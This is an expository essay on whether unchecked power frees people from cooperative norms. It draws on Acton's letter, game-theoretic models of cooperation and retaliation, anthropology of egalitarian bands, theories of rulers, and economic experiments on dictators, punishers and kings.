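# Does power free people from cooperative norms? Evidence from theory, experiments and leaders who mobilised whole nations

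## The claim that power corrupts, and four explanations of it

According to the old claim that power corrupts, people who gain unaccountable power over others stop following rules of fair dealing that they followed before. The English historian Lord Acton gave the claim its best-known wording in a private letter from Cannes on 5 April 1887, where he wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since tested versions of the claim on students, officials and heads of state, and have proposed rival explanations for the effect where it occurs.

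Acton's letter was part of a quarrel over a book review. Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and later a bishop, edited the *English Historical Review* and asked Acton to review two volumes of his own *History of the Papacy*. In a preface, Creighton had declined to moralise about the popes or to look down on anyone who had played a large part in European affairs. Acton sent back a denunciation so fierce that Creighton thought it "almost incoherent", as Babbage recounts in *The Place of Moral Judgments in the Interpretation of History*.

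In the letters that followed, the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), the two men argued over whether historians should judge popes and kings by the same morals as anyone else. Creighton thought that people in high office deserved some allowance because they acted for institutions, and wrongdoing on behalf of an institution, though still wrong, differed from wrongdoing for oneself. Acton disagreed, arguing that medieval popes had built the Inquisition, with its own tribunal, staff and laws, and that a historian who called them tolerant was hiding a crime. If historians were to presume anything, he wrote, they should presume against the holders of power, and more strongly as the power grew, because the law did not reach such people and historians had to judge them in its place. He followed this with the famous sentence, which he gave as the reason for presuming against them.

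Acton's line was therefore a rule about where historians should direct their suspicion. The Acton Institute's *Lord Acton's judgment* (2017) makes this point, and adds that most people who quote the line today take it as an attack on state absolutism, which Acton also detested. As a claim about behaviour, the line leaves room for exceptions with the word "tends", but its second half, that absolute power corrupts "absolutely", leaves none. Acton did not explain how power corrupts. He did not blame office alone, since he wrote in the next sentence that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority makes them worse. He also had more than greed in mind. His examples were murder and persecution, and in the maxims for historians that go with the letter he judged killing for religion the worst kind of killing and traced it to the better part of human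 nature.

Creighton answered four days later and conceded most of the facts. He agreed that men in power almost always have lower morals than the mass of people, though there is usually a point below which they cannot sink "with impunity". He and Acton disagreed far more about blame than about conduct. Creighton's remark about impunity comes closer to a mechanism than anything in Acton's letter, because it implies that how low the powerful go depends on what others let them get away with. Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, noticed that Acton's maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him, because if office corrupts the people who hold it, the office must share the blame. Historians have since mostly stopped passing moral judgment, but the claim that power corrupts has survived, and Acton's letter supports it with little more than a list of names. Edge's *Power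 Tends To Corrupt, And Absolute Power Corrupts Absolutely* offers the maxim as a basis for explaining Hitler and Stalin, but concedes that it is "not quite" an explanation.

### Power, norms and constraints

Power means control over what happens to other people. A manager who draws up the weekend rota has some power over everyone on it. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, an experimental study by an economist, uses nearly the same definition. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), three psychologists whose theory of power shaped much of the later research, define it more narrowly, as the ability to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, object that this is too narrow, because a charismatic leader can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, without paying or threatening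 anyone. This is a good objection in the case of political leaders, for whom the useful definition is a broad one that includes this kind of influence.

Power is *unchecked* when the people under it cannot effectively punish, refuse or remove the person who has it. The manager's power is checked because her staff can complain to the owner or find other jobs. A carer who looks after a bedridden man with no visitors and no telephone has almost unchecked power over him. Most cases lie between these two. The right to sue does not check a landlord's power if the tenant cannot afford a lawyer, which is why the definition includes the word "effectively".

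A *cooperative norm* is a shared rule that asks a person to forgo some private gain for the benefit of others. Examples are washing up after cooking in a shared kitchen and keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. A *social constraint* is anything other people can do to make a person worse off for breaking such a norm. Flatmates apply one when they stop cooking for someone who never washes up, or when they tell his next landlord about him. Punishment and removal from office are more severe constraints. In Keltner's (2008) model, much of the constraint comes from people with little power, who grant power to others and constrain it according to how far the holder serves the group.

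This vocabulary only partly fits Acton's persecutors, because a pope who burned heretics out of conviction was not taking anything for himself. But his victims, like those of an official who steals, could not stop him.

### Four explanations of one bribe

Suppose an official in a city's building-permit office handles applications for ten years under a supervisor who rereads his files, and he takes no bribes. The city then promotes him to head of the office, where nobody rereads his files, and within a year he is accepting money from developers.

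**Loosened constraint.** On this explanation, he has the same wishes as before but acts on them because he now risks less. Suppose a developer offers him a 5,000-dollar bribe, and exposure would cost him 100,000 in salary and pension. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, his expected loss is 10,000 and he refuses. If promotion cuts the chance to one in a hundred, his expected loss is 1,000 and he accepts. A more scrupulous colleague would refuse at any odds, so the same promotion would reveal the difference between them. Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, holds a similar view. In Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power*, he says he began his books believing Acton and came to think that power sometimes corrupts and sometimes cleanses but "always reveals". Butterfield had argued similarly about Napoleon, who was not held back by law, police or fear of disapproval.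 He said we do not know that we would have behaved better with the same freedom, because our circumstances keep even our desires small.

**Changed person.** In this explanation, the promotion changes the official himself. After a year of deference he feels that the city owes him something, and he has stopped imagining how a permit looks to the family waiting for it. In the standard theory, from Keltner and colleagues, power brings rewards and freedom, which turn people's attention to what they can gain and make them less inhibited, while lack of power brings threat and punishment, which make them cautious. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that power weakens compassion and the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view, "at least in the short term". The boundary between this explanation and loosened constraint is not sharp. The W.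 P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 400 studies whose lead researcher, Tyler Sabey, compares power to caffeine because it changes how people feel, and those feelings then amplify traits they already had.

**Selection.** People already disposed to break norms may seek power more often, or win it more often. On this explanation, the city's official applied for the post because he saw what he could gain from it, while colleagues who would have stayed honest did not apply. The worry goes back at least to Plato, who, as Sturm and Antonakis note, wanted to keep out of office anyone who would be tempted to use power for themselves. Modern support includes a finding that volunteers for a "prison study" scored higher on aggressiveness and narcissism and lower on empathy. This finding cannot show what power would do to people who did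 not volunteer, so it does not prove that power does not corrupt at all, as the Blog of the APA's *The psychology of political power* (2022) claims.

Selection also changes the advice for a decent person. The blogger acotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, points out that if power corrupts, such a person should avoid it, but if corrupt people merely tend to win it, he should compete with them. A reader commenting on the post undermines the second half of this advice by noting that people do not know their own characters perfectly. Someone may put the chance that he would misuse power at one in ten. But if people who would misuse it are four times as likely to obtain it, the chance that he would misuse it, given that he obtains it, is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. If they are nine times as likely, the chance is 50 percent.

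**Insecurity.** The official may be afraid. He owes his promotion to a councillor who expects a share, a rival wants his job, and if he falls his successor will open the files. He takes money to pay for protection, and then more to keep a clerk quiet. In *Freedom From Fear*, the Burmese opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi (1991) contradicted Acton's maxim, writing that "It is not power that corrupts but fear." She meant that fear of losing power corrupts those who hold it, and fear of power corrupts those subject to it. She describes four kinds of corruption in Burmese tradition, which come from desire, ill will, ignorance and fear, and argues that fear often causes the other three (full text at the Catt Center, Iowa State University). For example, a man may take bribes because he dreads poverty. Her essay argues from experience of a dictatorship and doesn't test the claim, but it yields a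 prediction that contradicts the loosened-constraint explanation.

### What would tell them apart

| Explanation | If chance decides who gets power | If someone restores a check | If the ruler becomes safe from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened constraint | Ordinary people break norms more, each according to what he already wanted | Conduct improves at once | Conduct worsens |
| Changed person | Ordinary people break norms more, even in matters that nobody ever checked | Conduct improves slowly or in part | Little change at first; worse if safety adds to the feeling of power |
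| Selection | Holders behave better than people who sought the post | The same person behaves while watched; in time the post attracts different people | Little change in the person, but a bad one stays |
| Insecurity | Norm-breaking rises mainly where holders have reason to fear a fall | Worse if the check threatens ruin, better if it also protects | Conduct improves |

The first column isolates selection. Sturm and Antonakis stress that outside the laboratory corrupt people may seek power, so a link between office and misconduct does not show what effect the office had. They want experiments that give randomly chosen people real power, with real money at stake. If these people break norms as often as those who fought for their posts, selection explains little of the misconduct. Gidseg instead studied who seeks power, letting players pay for control over a partner's earnings, and found that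 the players who hardly ever bought it may have been the best people to give it to.

Bringing back an official's supervisor should show whether he took bribes because the risk of punishment fell or because his character changed. If he stops when she returns, the lower risk seems to explain his behaviour fully. If he continues despite a much higher risk, or sincerely thinks he is owed the money, his character has changed. But Keltner and colleagues trace caution to threat and punishment in the first place, so restoring the threat might also reverse the psychological change, and his stopping quickly would then fit both explanations. His conduct where no supervisor ever looked is better evidence, because escaping supervision alone gives him no new reason to break private promises to his friends.

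The explanations conflict most sharply over what happens when a ruler is safe from removal, but their predictions depend on the kind of removal he had to fear. An election that turns out thieves is a constraint, because the ruler can avoid removal by not stealing. If he no longer faces that threat, the loosened-constraint explanation predicts worse conduct. A coup that may come however well he governs frightens him but doesn't deter misconduct. If he is protected from it, the insecurity explanation predicts better conduct, while the loosened-constraint explanation predicts no change. The ruler's fate after he falls is a separate matter, since the promise of a quiet retirement reduces his fear without weakening the voters' power to dismiss him.

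All four explanations may be true of the same person, but they imply different remedies. A city that blamed loosened constraints would hire auditors, while one that blamed selection would screen applicants more carefully or choose officials by lot. Shorter terms make sense if holding office changes people over time, but they could make matters worse if the problem is insecurity.

### Leaders who can remove the checks on themselves

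A mass-mobilising leader, one who brings a large part of a nation into active support of a common cause, can sometimes abolish the institutions that constrain him, whereas the head of a permit office cannot abolish the city's auditors. He is especially able to do so when followers obey him because they believe he has exceptional gifts, which the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority. His supporters could refuse him but don't want to, and the citizens who do are too few to stop him. Such leaders are an informative case because the same person holds power first with constraints and then without them.

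Supporters may have sensible reasons for letting this happen. Voters often back the removal of limits on a president, and *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) presents a model in which they do so knowing the consequences. Checks reduce what a politician can take for himself. But a politician who takes little from office is also cheap to bribe, and in a country with weak institutions a well-organised rich elite will do the bribing. Poorer voters may therefore prefer a president without checks. They accept that he will enrich himself because he will also carry out redistribution that the elite would otherwise have paid him to drop. Acemoglu and colleagues find this pattern in Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, and in their model it is more likely where inequality is high.

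Other appeals rest on trust in the leader himself. In August 1934 Rudolf Hess asked Germans to make Hitler both Führer and chancellor, arguing that a leader's conscience guarded against misuse of office better than parliament or the separation of powers could. He was asking them to presume in Hitler's favour, which Acton had refused to do for popes and kings. Econlib (2021) reprints Hess's appeal and notes that about 90 percent then voted yes, though a referendum under a dictatorship is a poor measure of support.

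The same leaders are a hard case because they are few, and they differ from other people and from one another. None received power at random. A person who gains a following on this scale has usually wanted it for years, lived among admirers, outgrown earlier restraints and made enemies who want him dead, so all four explanations fit him before anyone looks at the details. Many also rose during wars or economic collapse, when governments without such a leader acted harshly too. The permit office probably has a deputy who nearly got the job, whom an investigator can compare with the man who did, but national leaders of this kind seldom have a close counterpart who missed power by chance.

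## Theory: what keeps people cooperative, and what power does to it

National leaders are a hard case, so we start with one simple enough to calculate. Two farmers share an irrigation channel. Each season, each farmer can either do half the digging and take half the water, or shirk and take more.

| | The other farmer digs | The other farmer shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **He digs** | He gains 3 (R, the reward) | He gains 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
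| **He shirks** | He gains 5 (T, the temptation) | He gains 1 (P, the punishment) |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single season, a selfish farmer shirks whatever he expects his neighbour to do, because shirking gains him 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour works, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour shirks. So both shirk and gain 1 each, although they could have gained 3 each by working.

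The calculation changes if the farmers will meet again. Suppose each farmer digs until the other fails to, and then never digs again. Suppose also that a gain next season is worth only a fraction *d* of the same gain today. This fraction, the discount factor, is below 1 because people are impatient and because the relationship may end. A nine-in-ten chance of another season, on its own, makes *d* 0.9.

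A farmer who always digs earns 3 every season, which is worth 3/(1−*d*) today. One who shirks earns 5 now and 1 in every later season, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1−*d*). Digging is worth at least as much as shirking if *d* is at least (T−R)/(T−P), which here is 2/4, or 0.5. At a *d* of 0.9, digging is worth 30 and shirking 14.

Permanent retaliation is the harshest response available to the farmers. If each instead copies what the other did last season, *d* has to reach about 0.67 to sustain cooperation. The calculation shows only that cooperation *can* last. Two farmers who each expect the other to shirk have no reason to start digging, however patient they are.

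### When retaliation stops hurting, or stops coming

Suppose one farmer becomes strong enough to dig a deep well, or to hire armed men to take water, and can get 2.8 a season even after cooperation ends. Putting 2.8 in place of P raises his threshold to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. To stay honest, he must now expect the relationship to last about eleven seasons on average, up from two. At a *d* of 0.9, betrayal brings him 30.2 and honesty 30, so he betrays. If he can get 3 or more without cooperation, no amount of patience will keep him honest, because he loses nothing when the arrangement collapses.

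The same change in strength has the opposite effect on his neighbour. If the armed men leave the neighbour with nothing, the neighbour's threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and he has more reason than before to keep his side of the bargain.

Power can also work by preventing retaliation. Suppose the first farmer has no well or armed men and still needs the channel, but his neighbour may not notice the missing water or may be too frightened to complain. Let *q* be the chance that the neighbour answers a betrayal. Shirking once gains the farmer 2. If the neighbour answers, the farmer loses 2 in every later season, a loss worth 18 today if *d* is 0.9. He therefore keeps digging if *q* is at least 2/18, or about 0.11. In general, *q* must be at least (T−R)(1−*d*)/(*d*(R−P)) for him to keep digging.

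One chance in nine is low, so even weak checks can keep a selfish person honest in a long relationship. But this also means a check may weaken for a long time before anyone notices. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.2, this farmer behaves as before, but a further fall from 0.12 to 0.10 makes him stop cooperating altogether. A whole population would change more gradually, since people differ in their patience and scruples.

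The model can also include guilt. A farmer who would feel guilt worth 2 or more gains nothing by shirking, so he digs whether or not anyone can retaliate. With guilt included, the four explanations of corruption correspond to different changes in the model. Constraints loosen when P rises or *q* falls. If power changes the person, his guilt wears off. Under selection, people who feel little guilt are more likely to become owners of the well. Insecurity lowers *d*, even without panic or paranoia, because a man who expects to lose his land next year cares little about what his neighbour will do the year after.

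### Power as the other side's dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson gave the best-known account of where such strength comes from. In 1962 he defined one person's power over another as the second person's dependence on the first. People are more dependent the more they want what the other person controls, and less dependent the more easily they can get it elsewhere. The only employer in a mining town has great power over the miners because they need wages and nobody else pays them. If a second mine opens, he loses some of that power, even if he is as rich as before.

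Each side depends on the other. In the irrigation model, the farmer's dependence is R−P, the amount he loses each season if the arrangement ends. His well cut it from 2 to 0.2. Because R−P is in the denominator of the condition for *q*, this tenfold fall multiplies the required chance of retaliation by ten, from about 5 percent to about 53 percent when *d* is 0.95.

Emerson described four ways in which the weaker side can restore the balance. The miners can learn to want less, or find other work. They can offer the owner something he comes to value, such as public honour. Or they can form a union, so that he cannot replace one miner with another. Being depended on protects people only if they can withhold what the other side needs. A carer who lives on a bedridden man's pension needs him alive, but the man cannot threaten to stop the pension by dying.

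### How small bands hold down would-be rulers

Emerson's union has an old counterpart in societies without a state. Christopher Boehm, an American anthropologist, asked why people in small bands and tribes live more or less as political equals when chimpanzees, gorillas and people in kingdoms live in hierarchies. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he concluded from a cross-cultural survey that the followers dominate their leaders. He later argued, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, that hunter-gatherers are as inclined to hierarchy as anyone else, but that subordinates act together to keep ambitious individuals down.

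They have a graded set of sanctions for doing so, which anthropologists call levelling mechanisms. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints passages in which Boehm collected reports of such killings. Aboriginal groups in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, handed a "very quarrelsome" man with a reputation for magic to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men.

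Boehm pointed out that killing a bully was feasible because he had no bodyguards or police to protect him. A Hadza man in Tanzania could kill by stealth at little risk, and a spear let a weaker man kill a stronger one from a distance. Where clans feuded, killing a bully could bring revenge from his relatives, but his own clan could put him to death without starting a feud.

Such a coalition can stop more than bullying. Boehm describes the whole community as watching for any behaviour that victimises its members or sets them against each other. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* sets out the evolutionary side of his hypothesis: an alliance that could safely kill the strongest man could kill anyone, so persistent selfishness became dangerous for everybody. Over many generations, this would have favoured people who follow norms. If that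 is right, fear of the group helped to produce the human conscience, and some people now follow norms even when they have nothing to fear.

Boehm's rivals thought that equality needed no such enforcement. They argued that nomads cannot carry much property and have to share meat because hunts fail, so nobody can get far ahead. Boehm replied that egalitarian peoples include gardeners and herders as well as nomadic hunters, and that no single material circumstance applies to them all. Both explanations may be partly right. Ronay contrasts the Hadza, who share meat as insurance against failed hunts, with the Yanomamö of the Amazon, whose game gathers at particular river bends that a strong man can seize and hold. He expects men to gain more from dominance among the Yanomamö. On this view, material conditions determine how much a would-be ruler can gain, but he gains it only if the coalition fails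 to stop him.

Boehm's survey has weaknesses. He studied societies that were already small and uncentralised, which excluded those where a strongman had defeated the coalition and founded a chiefdom. The survey can therefore show *how* people hold leaders down, but it is a poor guide to how often they succeed. Boehm also had to judge intentions. He set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer did not believe they were deliberately picking out aggressive people. The equality he described was mainly among adult men. It is also uncertain how well recent foragers represent ancient ones. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that the main evidence for egalitarian ancestors comes from contemporary foragers, and cites signs of inequality and slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast as a challenge to that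 evidence.

Ronay and his colleagues tested one part of the idea, whether people will take risks to remove a domineering leader. They told 894 working adults, who met online for group tasks, that they had a leader, and varied how dominant he sounded in a written introduction. Members could then chat privately and vote to replace him. A challenge needed unanimous support, and if it failed, the leader could take away the challengers' bonuses. Many members still challenged a dominant leader, even when they could have complained to him directly or moved to another group without penalty. Gossip helped by showing members who else was unhappy before anyone had to act alone. In another experiment, with 352 master's students playing executive boards, dominant leaders won fewer votes than leaders who were low in dominance and high in prestige, meaning that others respected them for their knowledge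 or skill. Because the leaders differed in both dominance and prestige, prestige may explain some of the difference in votes.

Only a bonus was at stake in these experiments, whereas a challenger to a real despot may lose his life. But they do show that the difficult step in levelling is finding out whether others will join in. Rulers seem to understand this. Ronay recounts a study of millions of Chinese social media posts in which censors tended to delete posts that might stir people to collective action, but did not systematically remove posts that merely criticised the state. In terms of the irrigation model, the censors were trying to lower *q*, the chance that anyone answers.

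Farming made such coalitions much easier to beat. Stored grain and fenced land gave a few people wealth they could defend, pass on to their children and spend on soldiers, and farmers find it harder than foragers to walk away from a bad leader. People are also more willing to accept dominant leaders during conflicts between groups or economic uncertainty, when they hope the leader's aggression will protect them.

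### Two theories of rulers

Ridicule will not restrain a ruler who has soldiers and whose subjects cannot easily leave, but he may still have a selfish reason to treat them well. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why with a story about bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. Villagers who expect to lose the whole harvest plant very little. If one bandit settles down and keeps the others out, he can rob the same people every year. He then does better by taking a regular share as a tax and leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. He will even pay for roads, since he collects part of whatever they add to the harvest. Olson's historical example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, whose subjects preferred his heavy but regular taxes to the raids of roving bandits.

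The bandit has a limited interest in good government. If he takes half of all income, he gets only half of what a road adds, so he builds it only if each dollar spent raises income by at least two dollars. If the villagers governed themselves, they would build any road that raised income by more than it cost.

His interest also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose an estate is worth 100 and yields him 8 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for another five years, taxing it brings 40 and seizing it brings 100, so he seizes it. If he expects twenty more years, taxing it brings 160 (ignoring interest), and he leaves the owner alone. Olson thought subjects would prefer a ruler with a long and secure future, and that hereditary succession could help by giving a king reason to care about the kingdom his son would inherit. But he also saw that nobody can force even a secure absolute ruler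 to keep a promise, so subjects who fear he may change his mind will still invest less than they should.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists offered a different answer in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assumed that every ruler wants above all to stay in office and needs some supporters to do so. Their selectorate theory focuses on the sizes of two groups. The *winning coalition* is the group whose support keeps the ruler in power, such as a few generals or several million voters. The *selectorate* is the larger group from which the ruler could draw that coalition.

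The cheapest way for a ruler to please his coalition depends on its size. Suppose he has 100 million dollars and can either hand it to his supporters or spend it on clean water worth 50 dollars to every citizen. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them a million dollars, which is worth far more to them than the water. If he needs 5 million, each would get only 20 dollars in cash, so even a cynical ruler will choose the water. The two options break even at 2 million supporters.

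The size of the selectorate, the group of people eligible to support the ruler, determines how loyal his supporters are. A general who helps a rival to power cannot be sure that the rival will keep him. If a ruler needs 100 supporters and can recruit them from 200 officers, a defector has roughly an even chance of a place in the next coalition. If he can recruit them from a million party members, the chance is one in 10,000, and a supporter will stay loyal for a much smaller reward. So subjects do worst where millions are eligible to support the ruler and he needs very few of them. A mass party can produce this combination, because it adds many people who could replace an insider without giving them any say.

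The two theories disagree about a ruler whose absolute power is secure. Olson would expect him to govern fairly well out of self-interest, taxing at the rate that brings in the most over the long run and protecting the people who pay. In selectorate theory, a long reign doesn't lead a ruler to govern well, and may even result from bad government, since a ruler who needs few supporters can keep them by paying them and neglecting everyone else. The more secure their loyalty and the less it costs him, the more money he has left over. He may choose to spend it on irrigation, but his subjects have no way to make him.

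The two theories differ less on a ruler who is likely to fall whatever he does, because under both he has little reason to invest in the distant future. Any test on real rulers therefore has to separate how long they expect to stay in power from how many supporters they need, and rulers with small coalitions often last a long time.

Emerson's idea shows that Olson's argument also assumes the settled bandit depends on the villagers. He treats them tolerably because he lives off their work, which they can withhold by hiding grain, planting less or running away. If he had an oil field and foreign workers to run it, he could be as secure and far-sighted as Olson's argument requires, but like the farmer with the deep well, he would not need the villagers at all.

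Both theories assume that a ruler wants money or office, and predict his behaviour from that. Neither explains much of what horrified Acton. A bandit who wanted revenue would not burn productive taxpayers for heresy, and a ruler buying loyalty would have no reason to persecute people who threatened nobody.

### Why power might be pleasant

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed an evolutionary explanation for the wishes themselves. He argued that among our ancestors, men who used power to take several wives and favour their own children left more descendants. But a man who announced this aim would have found no supporters, and people are not good enough liars to hide it reliably. Selection would therefore have favoured men who sincerely believed that the current leaders were corrupt and that they themselves would rule for the good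 of all, but who enjoyed power once they had it.

The young revolutionary in this account is sincere, and when he later takes more than his share, it seems to him a fair reward for his efforts. This is a version of the changed-person explanation, in which power activates a disposition that the person already had but did not know about. It would explain why sincere rebels so often come to resemble the people they overthrew. Yudkowsky supported it with his own experience. After a reporter treated him unfairly, he realised that he could publish a one-sided account of the man without being challenged, and the thought gave him a surge of pleasure. He recognised the feeling and waited for it to pass. One man's recollection is thin evidence, but it is relevant because he felt pleasure in unchecked power before he had any.

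Yudkowsky himself raised the serious objection that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian. If nobody in a band could become a chief with many wives, selection had few chiefs to act on. Boehm's evidence is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, which requires rebels to have regularly become the new boss. The coalitions Boehm describes tried to stop anyone from taking the place of a bully they had brought down.

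The objection is not decisive. Boehm traces human hierarchy to an ape ancestor, so a taste for dominance could be far older than egalitarian bands. High standing also brought advantages even without chiefs. Ronay cites an analysis of 33 non-industrial societies in which higher-ranking men had more reproductive success, and *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that Hadza men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives. But good hunters cannot order their admirers about, so these findings make it plausible that people evolved to want standing but are weaker evidence that they evolved to abuse power.

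The other objection is that some of the worst rulers don't fit the theory. If evolution shaped men to turn power into wives and advantages for their children, dictators with nearly total power should have done this on an enormous scale. Mao fits that prediction better, but Hitler and Stalin took little compared with what they could have taken, and Hitler had no children. Both used their power mostly to get more power and to destroy people they regarded as enemies.

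A defender of Yudkowsky's account could fairly answer that people inherit feelings rather than goals, so a man may love power without ever using it for what made it useful to his ancestors. But the theory then predicts much less about how rulers behave, since someone who loves power for its own sake might build palaces, carry out purges or live frugally and work at a desk. The irrigation model does not assume an evolved taste for power. It predicts that any agents whose wishes conflict, human or artificial, will have less reason to compromise once they can win without doing so. The two accounts differ about people who gain power but have nothing to take with it. Yudkowsky's account implies that they will still enjoy having power, while under the irrigation model they have no reason to behave differently.

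## Experiments with money: taking away the other side's power to respond

The irrigation model predicts that a selfish person will take more once nobody can respond. Economists test this by paying people to play games, changing the rule that lets the other side respond, and comparing what the players do.

The simplest comparison is between two games that differ in whether the second player can refuse an offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the division or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. In the dictator game, the first player divides the money and the second must accept the division.

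An equal offer in the ultimatum game doesn't prove that the proposer is fair. Suppose she has 10 dollars to divide, and expects the other player to refuse an offer of 2 dollars half the time but never to refuse 5. The low offer gives her an even chance of keeping 8 dollars, which is worth 4 on average, while the equal offer leaves her with 5. So she would offer half even if she cared only about her own money, but would give nothing in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse.

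Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, ran both games for real money. Offers were much lower when the receiver could not refuse, so fear of refusal explained a good part of the generosity in the ultimatum game. But many dictators still gave money to a stranger who could do nothing to them, so fear of the other side is not the only thing that keeps people decent. Christoph Engel (2011) pooled the results of many such experiments in *Dictator Games* and found that most dictators give something, although the average gift is well short of half.

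A receiver with a little power may fare worse than one with none. *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) cites work by Handgraaf and colleagues in which proposers in an ultimatum game behaved selfishly until the receiver became completely powerless. Perhaps people bargain with someone who can resist a little but feel responsible for someone who cannot resist at all. If so, conduct does not always get worse as checks weaken.

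### One player who can punish the rest

Economists usually study cooperation in larger groups with a public goods game. In Hoeft and Mill's version, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common account. Each token in the account pays half a token to every player, so contributing a token returns two tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor. Each player ends with 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 50.

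In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had people play a game of this kind with and without a stage in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Without punishment, contributions fell over the rounds. With it, they were much higher, even when the groups changed every round and nobody could expect to gain later from punishing a low contributor.

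Those players were equals who could all punish one another. But equals sometimes punish the wrong person, and the victims may take revenge. Hoeft and Mill point out that modern societies therefore leave most punishment to institutions, which have to entrust it to particular people. They tested what such a person does when nobody can punish him.

The experimenters randomly chose one player in each group to be the punisher for all thirty rounds. After each round of contributions, he could cancel other players' tokens at no cost to himself. The other three could not punish him and could resist only by contributing less. In the low-power version he could cancel 30 tokens a round, enough to take 10 from each of them, which is exactly what a player gains by contributing nothing instead of everything. In the high-power version he could cancel 120, enough to leave all three with nothing.

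Hoeft and Mill counted a punisher as abusing his power when he held others to a standard that he didn't meet. If he punished someone for contributing 18 tokens and contributed only 5 himself, his abuse in that round was 13. More than 80 percent of punishers did this at least once in thirty rounds, which is a low threshold. The definition also includes a punisher who wants everyone to contribute more but raises his own contribution a round late. To check for this, Hoeft and Mill compared the standard each punisher imposed with his own contribution in the following round, and their results did not change.

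Punishers with more power abused it more as the game went on. Hoeft and Mill attribute this to psychology, because 30 tokens were already enough to deter shirking. This explanation is not quite convincing, because a punisher with 30 tokens can make three shirkers no better off than if they had contributed, but one with 120 can ruin them. Withholding contributions in protest is the only form of resistance left to the group, and it is weaker under a strong punisher because players risk much more by trying it.

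In half of the groups, everyone could see what each player, including the punisher, had contributed, while in the others players saw only the total. Showing individual contributions substantially reduced abuse by high-power punishers but did not reduce abuse by low-power ones. Hoeft and Mill call this surprising, since people made shameless by power shouldn't mind being watched. The result suggests that people with nearly complete power over a group may still care what the group thinks of them.

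Fischer (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, studied groups whose members had unreliable information about one another's contributions. Giving one player all the power to punish ended "perverse" punishment, the punishment of people who cooperate, but did not increase cooperation. A single punisher may therefore prevent some of the arbitrary punishment that occurs among equals, even if he exempts himself from the rules.

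In a later experiment, *Normative acceptance of power abuse*, Hoeft, Mill and Vostroknutov (2025) found general agreement that a punisher should not contribute little while forcing others to contribute more. But players who happened to be in a group with such a punisher thought his behaviour less inappropriate. In a press release about the study, which had over 280 participants, the University of Mannheim (2025) suggests that this helps corrupt institutions to last, because victims who regard abuse as normal resist it less. The finding concerns what people consider acceptable, and somebody may excuse a bad ruler and still vote him out. Still, exposure to abuse weakened disapproval, which is often the first step towards a social constraint.

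### Bosses and kings

Hoeft and Mill's punishers could destroy other players' earnings but not keep them. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) gave some players the right to take what others had contributed.

Players in groups of four shared a fund, which took one of two forms. In the first, the fund started empty and each player had 10 dollars. They could contribute any part of it, and the experimenters tripled each contribution. In the second, the fund started with 120 dollars and players could take money out, but they kept only 1 dollar of every 3 they removed. This is a common-pool resource, like a fishery that people can ruin by overfishing. In both forms, the players shared whatever was in the fund at the end. A group earned 120 dollars in total if it cooperated fully and 40 if it did not cooperate at all.

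Cox and colleagues also varied who had power. In the symmetric game, all four players chose at the same time. In the boss game, three players chose first, and the fourth saw their choices before making his own under the same limits. The king also moved last, but he could take everything that the others had put into the fund or left there. Each group played only once, under a procedure designed to keep individual choices private. The average choices that Cox and colleagues report imply these earnings for a group of four:

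| Who has power | Fund starts empty | Fund starts full |
|---|---|---|
| Four equals | Highest of the three | Highest of the three |
| A boss | About $80 | Slightly below equals; the gap may be chance |
| A king | About $71 | About $55 |

When the fund started full, having a boss who moved last made little difference, but groups with a king, who could also take everything, lost most of what they could have gained by cooperating. When the fund started empty, the losses were smaller and the differences less certain. Groups with a boss earned less than groups of equals, but the further drop under a king could have been due to chance.

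Kings took much more in the game where the fund started full than in the one where it started empty. When it started empty, the other three players contributed about 16 dollars in total, which was tripled to about 48, and the king took 63 cents on average. When it started full, the king removed the 30 dollars that any player could remove, then another 18 of the roughly 40 that the others had left. The 63-cent average may combine kings who took a great deal with kings who contributed their own money, but many kings clearly took much less than they could have.

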